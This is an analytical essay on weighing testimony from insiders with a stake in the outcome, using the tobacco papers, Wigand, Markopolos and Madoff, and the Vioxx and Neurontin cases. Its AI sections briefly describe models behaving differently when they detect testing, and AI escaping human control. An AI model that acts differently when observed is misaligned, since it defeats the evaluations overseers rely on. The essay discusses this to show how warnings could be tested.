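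The promise of research was the easiest part of the advertisement to check. Clarence Cook Little, who chaired the committee's scientific board, testified in a 1960 court case that it had not studied tobacco smoke. He said a study would be a waste of time because nobody had proved that smoke could cause cancer. A listener with no medical training could see that this reasoning was circular and that failing to study smoke broke the promise.

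Looking for a consensus would have worked less well. Weiner (1996) recounts in *The Cigarette Papers* that the American Medical Association (AMA) refused to endorse the US Surgeon General's 1964 report condemning smoking, and said more research was needed. Over the next nine years, tobacco companies gave the AMA's research programme $18 million. Anyone who followed Anderson's advice to consult leading scientific bodies would have found the AMA undecided, and would have needed to know about the money to see why its indecision was weak evidence.

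### The box from "Mr. Butts"

Merrell Williams, who had a doctorate in theatre, earned $9 an hour at a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, sorting the confidential papers of Brown & Williamson, the American arm of British American Tobacco (BAT). The Los Angeles Times' *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72; former paralegal fought Big Tobacco* (2013) describes how he smuggled out thousands of pages under his clothes. After the firm laid him off in 1992, a lawyer acting for him demanded $2.5 million from Brown & Williamson, but the company instead obtained a court order silencing Williams. Richard Scruggs, a lawyer helping Mississippi sue the tobacco companies, later bought Williams a house and a sailboat and paid him $3,000 a month for more than a year.

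Williams would have made a poor witness. He had no scientific training, had taken the papers in secret and had accepted money from the companies' opponents. But readers didn't have to trust him, because other people had written the papers. They needed to know only whether the papers were genuine and whether they gave a fair picture of the company.

As Glantz (1996) recalls in *Stubbing out the truth*, a box containing 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson's internal papers arrived at his office on May 12, 1994. Stanton Glantz was a professor of medicine in San Francisco and a well-known opponent of the tobacco industry. The return address named only "Mr. Butts", a cartoon cigarette, but Cummings and Pollay trace the papers to a paralegal at the company's law firm. Glantz put them in his university's library, where the company's lawyers inspected them the following February, declared them stolen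 and demanded them back. Glantz told Weiner that this settled any question about their authenticity. The company sued and lost, and the library posted the papers on the internet.

It was harder to know whether the papers gave a fair picture. Williams's job was to mark sensitive documents, so his collection probably contained more damaging pages than a random sample would have. Glantz told PBS that papers a congressman had separately obtained from Philip Morris were less comprehensive but completely consistent with Brown & Williamson's. Files from a second company are a better check on this selection effect than more pages from the same law firm.

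### What the papers settled

In April 1994, a month before the box arrived, the heads of seven tobacco companies had sworn to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The papers included a 1963 memo in which Addison Yeaman, then Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

An invented example shows why the memo was much more informative than the testimony. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the company's evidence pointed to addiction. If executives would deny it 98% of the time when it did and 99% of the time when it didn't, their denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 and barely changes the listener's estimate. Now suppose the company's top lawyer would write such a sentence 20% of the time if the evidence pointed to addiction and 1% of the time if it didn't. The memo then has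 a ratio of 20 and raises the estimate to about 95%. The 1% figure is low because Yeaman was writing for colleagues and had no obvious reason to exaggerate a fact that could ruin the company in court.

In July 1995, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) published five articles by Glantz and his colleagues on the papers. According to *Nicotine and addiction* (1995), staff at Brown & Williamson and BAT consistently regarded nicotine as the drug that explained why people smoked. The evidence covered 1962 to 1984, and officials wrote explicitly about addiction in the early years. *Environmental tobacco smoke* (1995) compares the industry's public and private conduct as concern about secondhand smoke grew. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examines how lawyers helped choose which outside scientists to fund. Weiner mentions one such scientist,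 a professor who in 1979 sent a paper to a tobacco lawyer for comment before submitting it to a medical journal.

*Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) argues that the lawyers' conduct also revealed what the companies believed. Lawyers steered scientists away from certain research, and a company that doubted the harm would have had no reason to fear new results. This is weaker evidence than the memos, because a company that sincerely thought cigarettes were safe might still worry that a smoker's lawyer could show a jury an ambiguous experiment.

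The Lancet's *AMA Rewrites Tobacco History* (1995) played down the findings, noting that the national press had reported most of them a year earlier. But according to Weiner, the *New York Times* reporter who broke much of the story had seen only about a tenth of the papers Glantz received. Glantz was also a campaigner with a stake in the result, and putting the papers online let anyone check whether he had read them fairly.

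### Jeffrey Wigand's claims

Jeffrey Wigand, a biochemist, ran research and development at Brown & Williamson from 1989 until the company fired him in March 1993. *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (Brenner, 1996) reports that he had earned $300,000 a year and managed a staff of 243. After firing him, the company sued him for discussing his severance terms and cut off his severance pay and the health insurance his sick daughter depended on. To get the insurance back, he signed a lifelong confidentiality agreement.

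CBS interviewed Jeffrey Wigand in August 1995, but its lawyers stopped the broadcast because they feared that Brown & Williamson would sue CBS for inducing him to break his confidentiality agreement. He testified against the company anyway that November, in Mississippi's lawsuit. CBS aired the interview, 60 Minutes' *Jeffrey Wigand Ph.D* (1996), on February 4, after *The Wall Street Journal* had published parts of his testimony.

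By then Wigand was earning $30,000 a year as a schoolteacher. He had lost his larger salary when the company fired him, before he had warned the public about anything, so the drop in pay was not a sacrifice he made to speak out. He told Brenner that he would probably have found another job and gone away if the company had left him alone. CBS had also paid him $12,000 to analyse another tobacco company's documents. His decision to testify is better evidence of his sincerity, because his lawyer had already asked whether he realised he could go to jail for it.

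His main claims differ in how much support they had from anything besides his word.

| What Wigand said | What other evidence there was |
|---|---|
| Brown & Williamson knew that it was selling an addictive drug | Yeaman's memo and other internal papers agreed |
| It used ammonia compounds to strengthen nicotine's effect | A company handbook described the process |
| It kept coumarin, a flavouring that caused tumours in laboratory animals, in pipe tobacco | Documents put its use as late as 1992; the company's lawyer admitted using it but called it safe |
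| A company lawyer cut about 12 pages from the minutes of a meeting where scientists discussed safer cigarettes | The lawyer testified that the chief executive had told Wigand to revise them |
| Thomas Sandefur, the company's president, told him to stop talking about a safer cigarette | None; the company said this was false |
| Sandefur lied when he told Congress he believed nicotine was not addictive | Papers by other officials, which could not prove what Sandefur believed |

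The agreement between Wigand and the company's papers on addiction is weaker evidence than it seems. Wigand told Brenner that he learned of the company's earlier health studies only after leaving, when he read the papers Williams had taken, so his account on that subject was not independent of them. He knew about coumarin from his own work, and the documents therefore confirmed his account of it more strongly.

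### Did the attacks on his character matter?

Brown & Williamson hired investigators to look into Wigand's life and a public-relations consultant to pass their findings to reporters. Their 500-page dossier contained allegations of shoplifting, domestic violence and lying on his CV. It even included the fact that he had once returned a knife to its maker as damaged. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says* quotes a company lawyer calling his life "a pattern of lies".

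*The Wall Street Journal* investigated the dossier on Wigand and found "scanty or contradictory evidence" for many of the serious allegations. It also found that, contrary to the dossier, he had never pleaded guilty to shoplifting. He had been charged over a bottle of liquor but not convicted. His wife accused him of hurting her during an argument in 1994, and the two gave Brenner conflicting accounts of that night. The accusation was serious, but it had no bearing on whether pipe tobacco contained coumarin.

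One charge against Wigand did bear on his evidence. He had earlier testified to the Justice Department that nobody could make a safe cigarette and that, as far as he knew, Brown & Williamson had never committed fraud. He later said that he was still bound by his severance agreement at the time and had followed the company lawyers' advice. If so, he had once given misleading testimony under pressure. His explanation is also a reason to give little weight to reassurances from anyone whose former employer controls their family's health insurance.

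Doubts about a witness's honesty matter most for claims that rest on the witness's word alone. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that Sandefur told Wigand to drop the safer cigarette. An honest witness would report the conversation only if it happened, and a dishonest one would report it either way. If the listener is 90% sure that Wigand is honest, his report has a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 0.1, or 10. If the dossier lowers that confidence to 60%, the ratio is 1 divided by 0.4, or 2.5:

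**estimate if Wigand is 90% likely to be honest: 10/11 = about 91%**

**estimate if Wigand is 60% likely to be honest: 2.5/3.5 = about 71%**

The same loss of confidence would leave the coumarin claim untouched, because the company had admitted it.

The ferocity of the campaign against Wigand was weak evidence that he was right, though some people took it as a sign that he was. A company facing billions of dollars in claims would want to discredit a damaging witness whether he was honest or lying. The industry also attacked its critics routinely. Landman and Glantz describe it suing researchers and trying to cut off their funding as a matter of strategy, with Glantz himself as their main example.

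### Counting experts on passive smoking

The industry's money also affected how divided the experts appeared to be. In *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Of these, 39 (37%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Authors who had taken tobacco money or participated in industry-sponsored activities wrote 29 of those 39.

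Barnes and Bero had both worked with Glantz on the Brown & Williamson papers, so they were not neutral. To guard against bias, they had two outside assessors judge each article's quality without knowing who had written it. After they allowed for quality, peer review, topic and year, an author's industry ties were the only factor associated with finding no harm. The odds of finding no harm were about 88 times as high for authors with ties, though the estimate is imprecise (odds ratio 88.4, 95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5).

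BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* misreported this as "88 times more likely", which the study's own numbers rule out. Authors without ties wrote at most 77 of the reviews (106 minus 29), and ten of those found no harm:

**lowest possible share finding no harm among authors without ties: 10/77 = about 13%**

Even if every author with ties had found no harm, they would have been less than eight times as likely to do so as authors without ties, which is still a very large difference.

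The association doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind, because companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger. Either way, the effect on a reader is much the same, as it is with industry-funded drug trials. Someone who only counted reviews would have thought scientists were really split, because more than a third of the reviews were reassuring. Three-quarters of the articles didn't disclose who had paid for them, so readers often had no way to correct for the funding. Newspapers and magazines gave a similar impression, with 168 of 272 articles on the subject calling the research controversial.

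### What the equivalent AI documents would be

Tobacco companies profited from reassuring smokers, so Wigand's warning went against the interests of the industry he came from. Some AI companies issue warnings themselves, and critics call those warnings marketing. An Anthropic employee who says that AI could kill everyone is repeating what the company's leaders say. A closer parallel to Wigand would be an insider who contradicted the company's public position by reporting that its leaders privately dismissed the danger or that a model was less safe than they had told customers.

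Private records could test both accusations. The best evidence on the first would be messages that executives sent one another in the same months as their public warnings. Financial plans would be less useful, because executives who sincerely feared the end of the world would still have no reason to budget for it. For a claim that a model is safe, the closest equivalent to Wigand's disputed minutes would be successive drafts of the model's safety report, along with any test results that managers or lawyers removed.

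Records could also show what companies think of their own voluntary promises. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document, written for a tobacco company in Britain, which showed that the industry knew its voluntary agreements did not work. The industry promoted them partly to avoid binding rules. A lawmaker would learn more from a similar memo about an AI company's safety pledges than from speeches in favour of them.

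Outsiders would have to allow for how they got the records. Among thousands of employees, someone has probably written almost anything, so one alarming or cynical message from a junior engineer would prove little. A memo from someone as senior as Yeaman, who decides whether to release a model, would count for much more. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts how tobacco companies' secrets came out through lawsuits as well as whistleblowers. Leaked records may be less complete than those from lawsuits, because a leaker chooses what to copy and a court can demand complete files.

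Even complete files from an AI company might show only what its staff believed and what their tests had found. Teague based his conclusion about cancer on 78 papers that other scientists could also read, and the disease was already killing smokers. The tobacco companies' internal documents revealed what the companies knew, but researchers outside the industry had established the danger without them. There is not yet comparable outside evidence on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

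## Can a financial insider who profits from a warning still be believed?

Harry Markopolos hoped for a reward when he warned the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about Bernard Madoff, one of the best-known figures on Wall Street. Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, paying existing investors with money from new ones while claiming to earn them steady profits. The fraud had reached about $50 billion when he confessed in December 2008. Markopolos was an insider in the investment industry, but he had never worked for Madoff and had no leaked papers to support his warning.

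### A rival who wanted a reward

In late 1999 Markopolos managed investments at Rampart, a Boston firm. He recalls in *Testimony of Harry Markopolos, CFA, CFE* (2009) that two senior colleagues asked him to copy Madoff's strategy so that Rampart could compete for the same clients. If he couldn't match Madoff's results, he had an obvious motive for calling them fake.

In his notes for the SEC, included in the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001), he argued that the firms were not competitors, since nobody could really copy Madoff's results. This defence is weak because it assumes what he was trying to prove. He also admitted that he wanted to expose Madoff so that he could stop hearing about the strategy at work. He wrote that if there was a reward for uncovering fraud, he "certainly" deserved it.

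In the same notes, Markopolos was unusually frank about what he didn't know. The first of his three possibilities was that Madoff was talented or lucky and that Markopolos himself was "an idiot for wasting your time". He put hearsay in a separate section and wrote that he had "no hard evidence of fraud, just suspicions". In 2009, after Madoff's confession, he told Congress that he had proved the fraud mathematically in less than four hours, but the notes are a better guide to how certain he was at the time.

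He made written submissions in 2000, 2001, 2005, 2007 and 2008, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures* (2009). He estimated that the fraud grew from $3–7 billion at the first submission to $30 billion at the third.

At first he thought Madoff might instead be front-running, or using knowledge of customers' orders to trade ahead of them. He changed his mind on a trip to Europe in 2002, when he met 14 banks and investment funds that all boasted that Madoff was closed to new investors but would make an exception for them. A front-runner would turn new money away, because it would lower his returns and make him easier to catch, but a Ponzi scheme collapses without new money.

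In his 2005 memorandum, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", Markopolos called front-running "unlikely" and a Ponzi scheme "highly likely", and listed about 30 warning signs. Institutional Investor's *The Number 29* mentions several, including the lack of an independent auditor, the restriction of access to the books to family members, and Madoff's suspiciously good timing. *Letter to SEC in 2005* (Skinner, 2008) reproduces passages in which Markopolos also boasted that very few people in the world had the mathematics to manage such investments, but a reader could ignore the boast because his best argument needed only multiplication.

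### Too few options

Madoff said that he bought 30 to 35 large American shares that together tracked an index of 100 companies, and used options to limit his gains and losses. He said he sold call options, which give the buyer the right to buy the index at a set price. Selling them would bring in income but give up some of the profit if the market rose sharply. He also said he bought put options, which give the holder the right to sell the index at a set price and so protect against a fall. According to a marketing document, the calls and the puts each covered an amount equal to the value of the shares.

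Markopolos looked up how many of these options existed. On May 2, 2000, the index stood at 776.75, and each contract covered $100 for every point of the index:

**calls: 102,745 contracts × $100 × 776.75 = about $8.0 billion**

**puts: 122,731 contracts × $100 × 776.75 = about $9.5 billion**

Madoff would have needed about 38% of all the call options in existence if he managed $3 billion, and about 88% if he managed $7 billion. Markopolos argued that other traders would have noticed anyone holding even a third. He took the figures from a newspaper and finished the check in less than half an hour.

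The count didn't prove that Madoff was a fraud, because it covered only options traded on an exchange. He could have arranged private contracts with banks, and he did tell the SEC that he traded in Europe. But any private contract would have had a counterparty who could say whether it existed, so the count still showed investigators whom to ask.

Markopolos's other main argument was that the returns were too smooth. Madoff reported only three losing months out of 87, while the American stock market had 26. In August 1998, when the market fell by 14.58%, he reported a gain of 0.30%. A listener has to trust Markopolos more here, since it takes experience to know how far such a strategy can limit losses. Others could check his comparison with a publicly traded fund that used a similar method. The fund earned 10.27% a year from 1993 to 1999, against Madoff's 15.62%.

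### What the SEC did instead of checking

The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, investigated why the agency had missed Madoff's fraud and issued a report in August 2009. His testimony to senators appears in the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010). Between 1992 and 2008 the SEC received six substantial complaints about Madoff, counting the versions of Markopolos's complaint as one. It never checked with an independent organisation whether Madoff was making the trades he reported.

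Kotz said that investigators discounted Markopolos partly because he mentioned a reward, which suggested to them that he was "only out for money". In a November 2005 email, *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc* (Lamore, Nee and Markopolos, 2005), Peter Lamore, an examiner who had recently inspected Madoff's firm, told colleagues that Markopolos wanted to make money from the alleged fraud and was on a "fishing expedition". Lamore added that the examiners' knowledge of Madoff's business refuted most of the allegations, but their inspection had concentrated on front-running.

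The message from Markopolos that Lamore was forwarding also explained that the SEC paid rewards only in insider-trading cases. Front-running might have qualified, but a Ponzi scheme would not. As Kotz pointed out, someone who cared only about the reward would have pushed the front-running theory, but Markopolos called it unlikely. His main accusation, that it was a Ponzi scheme, therefore went against his financial interest, though he added wording to protect his claim to a reward in case it was front-running. Any reward was also unlikely, since a review by the SEC (2010) found that its reward programme had made very few payments in more than 20 years.

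Suspicion of Markopolos's motives was only part of the failure. Kotz also blamed inexperienced staff, pressure to finish inspections quickly and too much trust in Madoff, who told junior examiners that he was on the shortlist to run the SEC. Simona Suh, the staff attorney on the case, had never investigated a Ponzi scheme. She testified to the SEC Office of Inspector General (2009) that the reward had no effect on her, but she was concerned that Markopolos had no personal knowledge of the fraud. She also knew that some of his earlier tips had led to very good cases and others to nothing. She asked her branch chief whether they should contact the people Markopolos had named, and was told no.

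The officials who doubted his motives or his access spent their effort judging him when they could have tested his claim. Examiners drafted a letter asking the NASD, a body that oversaw American brokers, for independent records of Madoff's trades. They never sent it, because they thought the reply would take too long to read. Kotz told senators that the reply would have been short, since there were hardly any trades to report. When his office compared Madoff's customer statements with records from the organisation that settled share trades, it saw at once that they didn't match.

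The staff did receive some answers. The NASD reported that Madoff held no options on a particular date, and a financial institution he claimed to use for his trades reported no activity in his account. The staff did not follow up on either result, although Markopolos's count would have led them to expect the first.

### What a test does to a stake

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a check like this reduces the importance of the accuser's motives. As in earlier examples, the listener starts with a 5% probability that the fund is a fraud. Suppose independent records would show no trades 99% of the time if the fund were a fraud and 1% of the time if it were honest. Finding no trades then has a likelihood ratio of 99. The table compares an accuser whose word is no evidence of fraud with two whose word is some evidence.

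| Likelihood ratio of the accusation | Estimate before the check | If the records show no trades | If the records show the trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 84% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 91% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34% | 98% | 0.5% |

Before the check, the listener's estimate depends heavily on who is speaking. Afterwards, the listener can be fairly sure of the answer even if the accuser has no credibility, because the evidence now comes from the records and the accuser only suggested where to look. This holds only if the records are independent. Markopolos warned in 2000 that Madoff's own brokerage produced the paperwork for his trades, so documents from Madoff could not settle whether the accusation was true.

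### Who exposes corporate fraud

Like many people who expose fraud, Markopolos had no official duty to find it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines all reported frauds between 1996 and 2004 in American companies with more than $750 million in assets. In a 2007 version of the study, employees had revealed 19% of the frauds, industry regulators 16%, the media and auditors 14% each, and the SEC only 6%. Before a 2002 law tightened the rules on company accounts, people and bodies whose job was to look for fraud had found just 35% of the cases.

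These figures cover only frauds that came to light, so they don't show how often an employee's accusation is correct. But people who listened only to official watchdogs would have missed most of the true accusations.

Macroresilience's *Employee Whistle-blowers as an Effective Mechanism to Uncover Fraud* (2010) quotes the finding that in 82% of cases the employee who exposed the fraud was fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Many had to move to another industry, and often to another town. These people had presumably thought that speaking would be worth it, so those who kept quiet may have expected worse.

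Auditors also had a reason to keep quiet, since they were more likely to lose the client if they exposed a fraud. Anthropic's draft bill would let AI companies pay their evaluators, who would face similar pressure because they would hope for another contract.

Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) quotes two exceptions to these weak incentives. Journalists gained from exposing large frauds, and some employees could bring a qui tam suit, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf over false claims for public money and keeps part of the money recovered.

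### Do rewards attract bad reports?

Rewards could make reports better or worse. Suppose reporting a fraud costs an outsider $20,000 in time and legal fees. If a successful report earns $100,000, reporting is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 20%. If it earns $1 million, reporting is worthwhile when the chance is above 2%, so a bigger reward attracts weaker tips.

But suppose an employee who has seen the false accounts would also lose $500,000 in future earnings. This employee would not report for $100,000 even if success were certain, but would report for $1 million if the chance of success were above 52%. The bigger reward therefore attracts both speculative outsiders and well-informed employees, and we can't tell from theory alone which group will be larger.

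The evidence from qui tam suits is encouraging. Dyck and colleagues found that the prospect of a reward helped expose fraud without increasing the number of frivolous suits. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, found that when the financial incentives were greater, people filed more suits, the government spent longer investigating them and joined a larger share, and defendants settled a larger share. Settlements alone would be weak evidence, because an innocent company may settle to avoid the expense of a trial. The government's decisions are more persuasive, because it has little reason to join a hopeless case. If money had mainly attracted opportunists, the government should have joined a smaller share.

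A financial stake can improve a person's testimony if they profit only when they are right. Qui tam rewards, which go to whistleblowers who sue on the government's behalf, probably have this effect because they are paid only when the accusation succeeds. A flat fee for every accusation would give people no reason to check the facts first. People who profit from being believed, whether or not they are right, have a reason to exaggerate.

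### Short sellers

Short sellers can profit from both true and false warnings. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. Someone who sells at $100 and buys back at $70 makes $30 a share, minus costs. If a company is hiding a fraud, the short seller gains when the truth comes out. But a false accusation can also push the price down for a few days, which may be long enough to buy the shares back at a profit.

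In *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (2010), Karpoff and Lou examined companies that had misrepresented their accounts. Short selling rose steadily above its expected level during the 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, and it rose most in the most severe cases. Misconduct also tended to be discovered faster when there was more short selling. Short sellers evidently noticed something that other investors had missed. But a study of guilty companies can't show how often short sellers bet against innocent ones, and a listener needs the rates for both groups to work out a likelihood ratio.

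In *Short and Distort* (2020), law professor Joshua Mitts studied 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on companies published online between 2010 and 2017. Share prices fell after the attacks and then rebounded sharply, which suggests that many of the claims were misleading. Mitts linked this pattern to manipulative options trading. He also analyzed writing style and found that authors who lost the market's trust switched to new pseudonyms.

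A short seller who publishes under a real name can't escape a bad record as easily as one who uses a pseudonym. But a pseudonym doesn't make a claim false, and Markopolos left his reports unsigned because he feared for his safety. Readers who can't identify an author can still check whether the report cites accounts, addresses or contracts they could look up. This check is also useful when the author is famous and has a large bet on the result.

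### Which AI warnings come with a test?

A shareholder who warns about an AI company's technology can profit from being believed, because the shares may rise long before anyone learns whether the danger was real. Listeners therefore have good reason to ask for a way to test the warning, which only some insiders provide.

| Warning | A test that a disinterested person could run | What stands in the way |
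|---|---|---|
| Anthropic weakened its promise to pause | Compare the old and new versions of the policy | Nothing |
| AI agents can break into real software | Repeat the attack on a copy of the software | Access to the model, and the risk of misuse |
| A model behaves differently when it can tell that people are testing it | Run the same task with and without clues that it is a test | Access to the model, and clues that the tester has missed |
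| OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop a training run after an alarm | Read the logs | The company holds them |
| Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence | Ask for the plan and have outside researchers assess it | Secrecy, and disagreement about what would count as a plan |
| The chance of human extinction within ten years is above 10% | None | The outcome lies in the future, and one outcome can't confirm a percentage |

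Testing an AI model is harder than checking Madoff's trades in one respect. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, whereas a clearing organisation's records don't change when an investigator reads them. A clean test result would then be less reassuring than clean trading records, though a bad result would still be informative because the model would have misbehaved even while being tested.

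The two cases also differ in who holds the evidence. Madoff's supposed trades should have left records with organisations he did not control, and the SEC had the power to ask for them. An AI company usually holds its own logs, test results and unreleased models, so checking David Robinson's account of the alarm would require OpenAI's cooperation or the power to compel it. If a company rents its computers, the owner's records might independently confirm when a training run stopped.

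The earlier table includes estimates made after a check, but a listener has no comparable check on the forecast of extinction. The speaker's stake therefore matters just as much as before, whether they warn or reassure. Either side could make its stake matter less by naming an earlier event that its forecast depends on. A researcher who expects AI to escape human control might say which ability a model would need to do this, and which test result within the next year would show that the fear was premature. Someone who expects no such escape could say which result would be alarming.

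## What do drug-company whistleblowers and industry-funded trials show?

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products, so doctors and patients have long relied on tests run by people who profit from a favorable result. Merck's painkiller Vioxx shows that such tests can reveal a danger and that a company can still explain it away.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vioxx in May 1999. Doctors hoped it would relieve arthritis without the stomach bleeding that older painkillers can cause. Merck's VIGOR trial compared it with one of those painkillers, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients. A medical journal published the results in November 2000. Twenty patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four taking naproxen. Merck said that Vioxx was safe and that naproxen had protected the other patients' hearts.

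A non-expert could test that explanation with one fact from a specialist. If Vioxx did no harm, naproxen must have prevented 16 of 20 heart attacks, or 80%. In the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), the record of a hearing held in November 2004, Gurkipal Singh of Stanford University says that naproxen could not work better than aspirin, which prevents at most about 35%. The naproxen group had four heart attacks, so with protection that strong:

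**heart attacks expected without protection: 4 ÷ (1 − 0.35) = about 6**

Naproxen could therefore account for about two of the 16 extra heart attacks. Chance can distort such small numbers, but probably not by enough for Merck's explanation to hold. Protection of 35% would make the risk with Vioxx look 1.54 times as high as with naproxen, which is below the 95% confidence interval of 1.68 to 20.13. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (rofecoxib is Vioxx's chemical name) later combined 11 observational studies and put naproxen's protective effect at only about 14%.

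### Three missing heart attacks

The original article made this sum hard to do because it gave percentages instead of the number of heart attacks. It also described the difference as a lower risk with naproxen, not a higher risk with Vioxx. Five years later the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), revealed in *Expression of Concern* that the article had left out three heart attacks, all among patients taking Vioxx.

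| Patients | Heart attacks with Vioxx, as submitted | Heart attacks with Vioxx, in full | Heart attacks with naproxen |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a medical reason to take aspirin | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Without one | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| All | 17 | 20 | 4 |

The omission made little difference to the total, but all three heart attacks were in patients who had no medical reason to take aspirin. Leaving them out supported a conclusion the editors called misleading, that the risk was different for patients who did have a reason. A reader might have thought that Vioxx endangered only people who already had heart problems.

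The three heart attacks became public in 2001, when the FDA released updated figures that anyone could use to correct the count. The editors assumed that the authors had learned of the heart attacks too late to include them. In November 2005 the editors saw a memo from July 2000 showing that at least two of the authors had known four and a half months before publication. The memo was available only because lawyers suing Merck had subpoenaed it.

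### The regulator's insider

Merck withdrew Vioxx on September 30, 2004, because of the results of another of its own trials. *Failing the Public Health* (Topol, 2004) reports that 3.5% of the patients taking Vioxx had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% of those taking a placebo. Because a placebo doesn't protect the heart, Merck could no longer explain the difference by saying that the comparison drug did. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* combined 18 trials and found that the danger was already visible by the end of 2000, when patients taking Vioxx had 2.3 times the heart attack risk of other patients. It concluded that Vioxx should have been withdrawn several years earlier.

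David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, testified to the Senate seven weeks after the withdrawal. As an insider at the regulator, he had seen how it treated evidence of danger, but he had no special access to Merck's private discussions. Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, said managers had pressed him that August to change the conclusions of a study he had spent nearly three years on. The study had found that high doses of Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death 3.7-fold compared with a rival drug, Celebrex. A senior manager called the study "a scientific rumor" at a meeting eight days before the withdrawal.

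Graham told the senators that his own study implied nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. Applying the risks from Merck's two trials gave 88,000 to 139,000, which he thought more realistic. He said that 30–40% of those people had probably died, which the Los Angeles Times (2004) calculated as 26,000 to 55,600 deaths.

His superiors rejected these figures. Steven Galson, who ran the FDA's drug centre, called them "junk science", according to KFF Health News' *FDA Allows Research on Painkiller Vioxx by Graham To Be Published*. Sandra Kweder, acting director of the office that had approved Vioxx, told the senators that "these are not real deaths" but the output of a mathematical model. She added that the same proportion of patients had died in both groups of the VIGOR trial, and that Vioxx protected the stomach in a way no similar drug had been shown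 to.

Kweder was right that nobody could count these deaths directly, since doctors can't tell which heart attacks a drug caused. But that is true of most such estimates, including those for smoking. Her point about VIGOR is weaker than it sounds, because if 30–40% of heart attacks are fatal, 16 extra ones would mean about five or six extra deaths among 8,000 patients, too few to distinguish reliably from chance. Graham's own two figures differed fivefold, so the size of his estimate remained uncertain. The evidence that Vioxx caused heart attacks was much stronger, and by then Merck had accepted it.

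Graham and Kweder each had a record to defend. Graham told the senators that he had recommended withdrawing 12 drugs and that only two were still on sale. That is impressive, although his recommendations had helped bring about some of the withdrawals. Kweder's office had approved Vioxx and was also responsible for acting against it if it proved dangerous, which Graham called an inherent conflict of interest. A government body that approved AI models would have the same interest in defending its approvals.

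The FDA admitted that a senior manager had secretly contacted the Government Accountability Project, a group that helps whistleblowers, and the BMJ (2004) reported that the manager had tried to discredit Graham. This is evidence about how the agency treated dissent, but not about whether Graham was right about Vioxx, since medical authorities also condemned Andrew Wakefield, whose claims about vaccines were false.

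When a senator asked Graham which other drugs worried him, he named five but said he had not fully evaluated them all. Kweder saw no reason to single those five out. A listener could reasonably have believed Graham about Vioxx, which he had studied for years, and waited for more evidence on the others.

### A salesman's view of Neurontin

The whistleblower David Franklin, a microbiologist, joined the drug company Parke-Davis, part of Warner-Lambert, in 1996 and left after about four months. The FDA had approved the company's drug Neurontin for epilepsy. American doctors may prescribe a drug for conditions it isn't approved to treat, which is called off-label use, but companies may not promote it for those conditions. Franklin said his job was to use his scientific credentials to persuade doctors to prescribe Neurontin for conditions such as pain and bipolar disorder, with little evidence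 that it worked.

Franklin's qui tam suit made the company's internal marketing papers public, so the accusation no longer depended on the word of a man who had worked there four months. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, list the allegations as aggressive off-label marketing, kickbacks to doctors who prescribed a lot of the drug, and false statements about its safety. Warner-Lambert settled in 2004 for $430 million, and Franklin received about $24.6 million.

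Franklin could know what his managers had told him to say about Neurontin without knowing whether the drug relieved pain. Similarly, an AI company's salesperson could be a good witness to misleading claims about a model's safety without being able to judge how safe the model was.

### What 26 whistleblowers said about themselves

Kesselheim and colleagues looked for people like Franklin in 17 federal cases against drug companies, all settled between 2001 and 2009. They identified 42 whistleblowers and interviewed 26, of whom 22 had worked for the company they accused.

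All 26 said the reward had not motivated them. Eleven cited personal integrity, seven public safety, seven justice and five protecting themselves from blame, and some gave more than one reason. Only six had set out to bring a qui tam suit. The others had gone to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or had followed the advice of friends or family.

Eighteen of the 22 employees had first tried to fix the problem inside the company. Managers told four of the 22 that the conduct was legal. They dismissed the complaints of 12 and ordered them to do as they were told. Eighteen said the company had pressured them, and at least eight described the financial consequences as devastating. One lost two houses and a retirement fund. Thirteen of the 26 whistleblowers reported health problems caused by stress, and only two of the 22 employees still worked in the industry after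 the settlement.

The rewards ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million, and the cases took nearly five years on average. Most of the whistleblowers thought the money was small compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers. Even so, 22 of the 26 believed they had done something important.

People rarely tell an interviewer that they acted for money, as Kesselheim and colleagues acknowledge. Gibson Dunn (2011), a law firm, found the result "difficult to accept" and pointed to Ven-A-Care, a small Florida company that received $155.6 million in awards for reporting several drug companies. But Ven-A-Care was an outsider, and the four outsiders in the interviews reported none of the hardships that the employees described, so money could more easily explain why outsiders report companies.

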